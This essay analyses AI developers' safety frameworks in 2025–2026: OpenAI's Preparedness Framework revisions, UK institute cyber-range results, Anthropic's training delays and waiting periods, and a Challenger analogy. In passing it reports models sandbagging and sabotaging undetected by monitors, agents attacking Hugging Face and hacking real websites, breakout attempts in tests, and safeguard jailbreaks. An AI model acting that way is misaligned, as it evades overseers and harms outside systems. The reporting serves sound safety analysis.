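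In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the doubling rule with a list of events that would trigger testing. It would test every frontier model it planned to release, any AI agent that substantially advanced the frontier (even if only staff used it), and major changes to how people could use an existing model. It would also test small updates that proved unexpectedly capable. The new framework set no limit on how much effective compute could grow between tests, though OpenAI could test a model partway through development if its forecasts suggested danger.

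OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up. This is a good reason to distrust a rule based on doublings of training computation, since a model might improve a great deal between them. But a test triggered by an unexpected improvement happens only if someone notices the improvement. OpenAI also adopted a default that depends on most updates being small. A model made by fine-tuning or compressing one below the High threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there was reason to suspect a significant gain.

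The 2025 version of the framework was stricter in at least one respect, because it lowered the threshold for rating a model Critical for hacking. Under the 2023 version, a model met that threshold if it could find and exploit flaws of every severity in all software projects, which hardly any model could ever do. The 2025 version required this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

Other changes removed early warnings. The 2023 draft had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were, even if they triggered no action. Their loss matters especially to someone who expects gradual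 progress, who would rely on intermediate levels for warning. OpenAI also gave less priority to the safety drills it had planned to hold at least yearly. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company also no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk.

Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it had no such models and expected to update the policy before it had any. Leaving the hardest safeguards until later is reasonable only if warning signs will appear in time, so the delay is fairly good evidence that an expectation of gradual progress shaped the policy, though OpenAI did not give that reason.

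OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version before Astra reached that level. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. ConductAtlas (2026) records that by August 19 the company had replaced the April 2025 policy among the featured documents on its safety page. OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it assessed Astra.

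### If a rival goes first

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

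The last condition limits a race to the bottom between two companies. If both followed the same rule, the less careful one could not cut its safeguards further in response to the other. But a single reckless developer could lower the standard for all the others, since their safeguards would only need to be slightly better than that developer's. The main protection would then be the requirement not to increase the overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether a change meets that requirement.

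Competition is the obvious explanation for this clause, because it applies only when a rival acts. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, linked it to growing pressure on AI companies to release models quickly. A company could want the freedom to adjust its safeguards whether it expected smooth progress or sudden jumps. When OpenAI announced Astra's rating and release, it did not invoke the clause and said the model's safeguards met its standard.

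### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. It made a similar case for automation in its updated framework, published the same month, with in-depth, expert-led evaluations to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

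Automation can explain why the same tests take less time. It helps less with tests in which experts try one approach after another, and the 2025 policy lists human red-teaming and biology laboratory studies among the possible deep dives.

In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Checking a repair takes time at the end of the process, when a release is closest.

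Two months later OpenAI gave a few companies early access to GPT-5.6. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026), OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its protections. The institute tested a pre-release version of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, over four days, from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published that model's system card on November 17. These figures are not directly comparable with the Financial Times report, because some describe tests of a model's abilities and others describe tests of its safeguards, but they show that outside testing could still be very short more than a year later.

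Either gradualism or competition could explain shorter tests. If each model closely resembles the last, earlier tests answer many of the questions about it. If rivals are about to release something better, a company loses customers by spending a month on testing. But the two explanations would lead a company to shorten different tests. A gradualist should save time on small updates and keep long tests for large advances, whereas a company worried about rivals has the most reason to rush the tests of its biggest models.

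OpenAI spent about four weeks strengthening Astra's protections after its first warning, which fits the gradualist pattern better. But a recent serious security incident had given the company other reasons to be careful. The framework cites faster releases, not smooth progress, as the reason for automated testing. Competition probably explains most of the pressure to shorten testing, and gradualism helps explain why the company thought shorter testing was safe.

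### The UK institute's hardest network

The institute tests hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. The company network that Mythos Preview broke into in April 2026 was a small, weakly defended range called The Last Ones. The institute then built harder ranges, and on December 1 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them.

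Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute deliberately left a route into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

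Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe what ordinary users can do. The network had automated defences but no security staff to spot intruders and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models still had no login details, but in effect started as if they had already gained a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

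The test therefore cannot show whether the models could avoid detection or cause lasting damage to a company that was defending itself. The institute regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' ability, because a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one. The institute plans to run separate tests of an attack from outside and an attack from an existing foothold, which would show how much the setup error mattered.

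### A sudden jump or a pass mark

The rise from no successes to 23 in 23 completed attempts looks like the kind of single-step jump that Google DeepMind's plan assumes is rare. Luck is unlikely to explain the Astra models' record, since a model with a 78% chance of success per attempt would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20.

However, the result counts only complete successes, so it does not show how close Sol came. Since an attack has many steps, modest gains on each can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. Thesis9 reports the institute's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts.

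Time and cost are more gradual measures than pass-or-fail results. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much. Suppose, for illustration, that the step from Sol to GPT-6 Astra had been the same size. Sol would have needed almost five days and $1,100 for a typical success, and any time limit much shorter than that could have made it fail every attempt. The pass-or-fail results would look like a sudden change even though both steps were the same size.

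Tests with many separate tasks offer better evidence than this hypothetical. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, gives results on 226 challenges that use real systems. gentic.news reports scores on the UK institute's expert-level tasks, and Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

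| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: no successes | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Irregular's 226 challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 (15%) | GPT-6 Astra: 86 (38%) |
| UK institute's expert tasks | GPT-5.4: 52.4% | GPT-5.5: 71.4% |
| The Last Ones | Early Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | Later Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |

Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol but still failed 140 of them. That is a large improvement, but far from a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. Results on The Last Ones also show an intermediate stage, in which models could complete the whole attack but not reliably. GPT-5.5 completed it in two or three of ten attempts, depending on the report.

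Perfect scores can also exaggerate progress. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

These results do not rule out a jump, because progress from one OpenAI model to the next was uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws Sol found, so Sol had not reached a new threshold. Astra came soon afterwards and was far better. A safety buffer based on the improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol would have been much too small.

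Outsiders would also need to know how much more computing power and research went into Astra than into Sol to decide whether Astra was a jump in the sense that matters to gradualists. OpenAI's safety posts about the model do not give this information. A model with a new major version number may well have taken far more computation to train, in which case a big improvement could still be on trend. But the trend had already steepened by May 2026, when the institute said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had progressed well above earlier trends, according to *AI cybersecurity updates for MDASH, Mythos, and GPT-5.5* (2026).

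Most likely, hacking ability was rising unusually fast and Zero Energy made a large step look like a complete transformation. This offers limited comfort to the people who defend networks. NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to last much longer. The institute repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no sign that the acceleration was slowing.

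### Whether the safeguards were ready

OpenAI had identified the danger four months before the Zero Energy results. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and started monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing.

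OpenAI responded quickly, before it was certain. But when it made the announcement it was still putting some of the stricter controls in place, so they were not all ready when the ability appeared. In the worked example from 2023, OpenAI had six months' warning about a model still in training, but in 2026 it discovered the problem by testing a model that already had the ability, or was close to it.

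OpenAI had earlier warnings. In February, six months before it suspected that Astra was Critical, it released the first model that it treated as High for hacking. The lower threshold came first, as gradualists would predict, and OpenAI strengthened its hacking safeguards with each later release. It also had most of a year, from April 2025 to February 2026, to specify what a Critical model would need. That was enough time to write the standard, though perhaps not to build everything it called for.

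OpenAI continued some work on the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said that the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for future versions until August 28, but it attributed those pauses to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The 2025 policy required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so continuing under new controls fit a narrow reading of it. The separate expectation that OpenAI would update the policy before any model became Critical seems not to have been met.

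According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI also used the delay to give vetted security teams a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, to help companies prepare for attacks that AI systems carry out by themselves.

By the time OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it judged the safeguards good enough. In its tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of harmful hacking requests designed to get round its training, compared with 41% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore added other safeguards, including automated checks on conversations, stricter limits for suspicious accounts and restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

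It also tested whether the model would cause trouble by itself. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI relied partly on monitoring when it released Astra, its first model at the Critical level, but this safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI saw these results mainly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra better behaved than Sol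 overall.

In November OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical too. It told the Guardian that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the UK institute tested, and that it had added extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The institute succeeded with the safeguards switched off, so its result supports the Critical rating but isn't evidence of how well those safeguards work.

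## Anthropic's waiting periods and the 2026 calls to slow down

When OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026, its policy still included a promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards. In February, Anthropic had given up its own promise to pause, but by the end of the year it had delayed a training run and asked Congress to slow down the whole industry. The main change in between was in Anthropic's view of how fast AI was speeding up its own development.

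### Dropping the promise to pause

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, and to pause if it could not. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to the industry-wide measures only if it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

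Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. Fortune (2026) quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Fortune judged that the new policy left the company significantly less constrained by its own rules.

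This argument is about rivals, and it applies equally whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps. If anything, gradualism would have made the old promise easier to keep, because a company that sees a threshold coming has time to prepare and may never need to pause. Competition therefore explains the change much better than gradualism does.

### Signs that AI was speeding up research

In June, Anthropic published an essay that described progress as mostly incremental and included internal data on how much AI was contributing to its own development.

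| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3-fold (May 2025) | about 52-fold (April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Model's next research step judged better than the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

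A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the second test. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, using about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

Each result has a weakness. Anthropic says the amount of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Claude itself judged whether the coding sessions had succeeded. For the last row, the company chose 129 moments at which the human researcher had taken a wrong turn, so the models were compared with unusually poor human decisions. The supervision result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The data are strong evidence that AI had become much faster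 at carrying out research that others had defined, and weaker evidence that it could decide what to research.

### The staff letter and Amodei's first essay

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories were self-selected, and almost a quarter stayed anonymous, so the letter cannot establish what a typical employee thinks. Someone could also support developing these tools without wanting to slow down yet. But the signatories were clearly concerned about the automation of AI development, and a committed gradualist could share that concern.

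Dario Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Earlier in the year he had described AI's abilities as rising smoothly, but he now wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His other reason for pacing the frontier was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

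Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

He also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so using them to study the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

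This argument for slowing down assumes that progress is continuous, because studying today's models is useful only if the dangerous ones will resemble them. OpenAI used the same premise in 2025 to argue for releasing models. The premise favours speed if researchers can learn from each generation before the next one arrives and delay otherwise, and acceleration leaves them less time to learn.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

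Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by automated research. Ajeya Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic, in a filing for its planned share sale, said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR, which had just spent months investigating the question with access to Anthropic's private data, but did not take part in the investigation herself.

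METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra concluded that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

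The estimate had been close to the threshold for months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. A private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little when the uncertainty is this wide, but it can determine whether a company has to act.

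Cotra also estimated how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithmic efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in efficiency, or about four to nine times. Good ideas get harder to find, so Cotra put the labour speed-up needed by late 2026 at around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

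In April, Anthropic had thought that doubling progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold. On that assumption, a 12-fold gain would make progress only 1.6 times as fast. METR's range includes both 1.6 and 2, so its measurements cannot show which model is right.

### The measures of November 2026

On November 30 Amodei announced, among other changes, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft, and was not responding to an incident. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

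Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow longer. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders of capabilities work, to safety and security.

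The 14-day wait is an internal deployment gate, and it is much longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. It keeps a new model out of capabilities research from the start, though safety researchers can apparently still use the model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially.

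Nine months after arguing that a pause by one company might not help, Anthropic delayed its own work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The two decisions are compatible because a pause under the old policy could have lasted indefinitely, while a six-week delay risks much less of the company's lead. But the new measures are voluntary, so Anthropic can end them more easily than it could have abandoned a published commitment.

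### How much the waits slow progress

The waits are easier to judge against the recent pace of progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2<sup>*d*/110</sup> over *d* days. The table compares this doubling time with the earlier one of seven months and a hypothetical one of 1.8 months, which assumes the pace doubles again.

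| Length of wait | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| Six weeks | 15% | 30% | 70% |
| 60 days | 22% | 46% | 114% |
| 90 days | 34% | 77% | 212% |

Researchers keep working with the previous model during a wait, so these percentages overstate its effect. If a new model would make them *r* times as fast, holding it back for *W* days means they lose *W* × (1 − 1/*r*) days of progress at the new speed. A 14-day wait therefore delays them by a little over a day if the model speeds up research by 10%, and by a week if it doubles the speed.

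Anthropic adopted the wait because of acceleration, but each wait has the most effect when a single model is a large leap over the previous one. When models improve in small steps, the delays matter little until they have accumulated over many generations. A legally required wait could miss some small steps because it would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

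The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The estimate for these longer waits generously assumes that they would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

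The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect. The group's model predicts that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods than it would have had in November. At the current pace, time horizons grow by only 1% to 2% in two or three days.

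The estimates are highly uncertain, and they measure only how far the waits postpone new abilities. A company could also use six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, which would be valuable even if the next model were just as capable and arrived on almost the same date.

### What should trigger a wait

A law on waiting periods has to specify which models they cover. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives reasons to doubt training computation as a test, although it is an obvious choice because regulators can express it as a single number. Algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outside estimates of the computation used had typically been too high.

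A limit on training computation can quickly become ineffective. Anthropic's 2024 figures imply that effective compute would rise 8.4-fold a year even with no growth in computing power. A company could therefore quadruple its effective compute in less than eight months without using more computation to train a model.

Kaplan's disclosure also worried people who want international limits on AI. A LessWrong commenter argued in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that such limits depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing power.

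Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed a different test in November. Developers would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and would not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike training computation, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the company's own code, and found that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the preceding years.

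But pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that limiting pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and to use the waiting time to find better training methods.

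Companies could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its high loss would make it look weak. They still think limits on loss would be better than nothing.

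Even a good measure of general ability could miss the models that would speed up AI research the most. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, about a month's progress, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A wait intended to slow automated research should therefore depend on research ability, which is harder for an outsider to measure than computing power.

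Computing power may be more useful as a limit on research than as a trigger for individual models. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on capabilities research and that independent auditors check the figures. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, far longer than Amodei's waits would.

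### Too little, or too convenient

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks Anthropic's measures fall far short. He believes researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, so making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown with China. Amodei replies, in part, that even short delays have serious consequences in a race. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces his argument that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland instead concludes from the small American lead that no domestic slowdown can be long enough without an agreement with China.

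A related objection came up in June, when Anthropic first raised the idea of slowing down. Willison (2026) reproduced a post whose writer accused Anthropic of doing the opposite of what it should. The writer argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access, which would keep the frontier from advancing and prevent a concentration of power. The 14-day wait imposes the proposed restriction, but the company can use the model for as long as it likes afterwards.

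Others doubt Anthropic's motives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that he did not think the company's call was genuine, and that there was no chance of a slowdown anyway. Amodei has acknowledged accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. In October a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic gave critics another reason for suspicion. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it.

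Parts of the November proposal are hard to explain as regulatory capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas and opposes weakening companies' legal liability for harm. Anthropic's safety policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. If "significantly greater" means more capable than any model already in use, the wait would mainly affect whichever company is ahead. But a leader that fears being overtaken could benefit from a rule that slows everyone.

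Six weeks without a training run and the loss of senior capabilities staff are real sacrifices, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's concern is only for show. They are weaker evidence that the measures are adequate. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei about liability and state laws, still considers the industry's best practices "woefully inadequate".

### How quickly problems appear

A fixed wait protects people only if staff can find a dangerous problem before the wait ends. Some problems, such as a model often trying to escape from its test environment, appear almost immediately. Others are rare or appear only in particular situations.

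Anthropic was slow to discover that models had unintended internet access during testing. Mowshowitz's review of the August report describes 141,006 such cases, including three incidents in which a model hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to carry out a large review of old records.

Three incidents in 141,006 is about one in 47,000. Suppose a new model misbehaves at that rate, independently in each test, and the company runs 5,000 similar tests a day. The chance of at least one incident is 77% after 14 days and reaches 95% after about 28. Somebody must also recognise the incident, which Anthropic failed to do. Better monitoring could therefore achieve more than a longer wait.

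More tests would not help much with a problem that appears only when the model does real research. During the wait, Anthropic keeps the model away from capabilities work, where it might, for example, tamper with its successor's training. The company can simulate that work, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the test, so staff might not see the problem until the wait ends.

If a waiting period ended only when the company had met a safety standard, its length would not depend on a guess about how long discovery takes. Anthropic's training delay works somewhat like this, since the company will extend it if alignment and security are not good enough by January. But someone has to judge whether the model has met the standard, which is far harder for an inspector to check than whether 14 days have passed, and a company in a hurry may judge generously.

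## The Challenger launch and the acceptance of small steps in risk

Much of the research on how organisations misjudge danger starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had known for four years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in these joints. They accepted the damage on each flight largely because earlier flights had survived similar damage. A company that judges each AI model by comparing it with the last one could make the same mistake.

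### How the damage became acceptable

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between a booster's steel segments, with the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. In a 1979 memo, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". NASA kept the design, and the shuttle first flew in 1981.

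The table covers field joints, which workers assembled at the launch site, and nozzle joints at the bottom of the booster. Challenger's fatal leak was in a field joint.

| Flight | Joint temperature | What inspectors found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a field-joint ring | No mention at the next flight's top-level review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA flew again, accepting that some erosion might recur |
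| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Soot had passed the first ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle joint's first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the backup had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle-joint erosion, and soot past the first ring in two field joints | No mention at the next flight's top-level review |

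To assess the damage after flight 41-B, the engineers relied on a calculation that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and on a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. That left a margin of about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which raised the margin to almost 40%.

Flight 51-B then produced nearly twice the supposed maximum erosion. The calculation had assumed that the first ring would seal, and on this flight it never did. Marshall said that putty in the joint had hidden a faulty ring during the leak test before launch, so NASA raised the pressure of that test. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, replied that the field joints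 had already been getting the stronger test.

The stronger test blew holes in the putty that was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings. Damage to nozzle joints rose from 12% of flights to 56% after the first increase in pressure and to 88% after the second. NASA and Thiokol knew the test could cause this damage but wanted to be sure each ring could seal. Each of their decisions had a technical reason but also made damage seem more normal.

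Information about the problem shrank as it moved up the organisation. After flight 51-C, Marshall's review included an 18-page analysis that raised cold as a concern. At the top-level review nine days later, the analysis had become a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. The most senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers.

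Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, objected that NASA took its successful flights as evidence of safety, when the erosion was a warning that the joint was not working as designed. A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it seems. Challenger's last launch was the programme's 25th, and even if every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance that the first 24 all returned safely.

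### The dispute over temperature

The forecast for the morning of the launch was about 26°F. The Commission's flight record lists Challenger's joint temperature as 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. This was a large step, however gradual the earlier ones had been, because all the earlier flights together had covered a range of only 28 degrees, from 53°F to 81°F.

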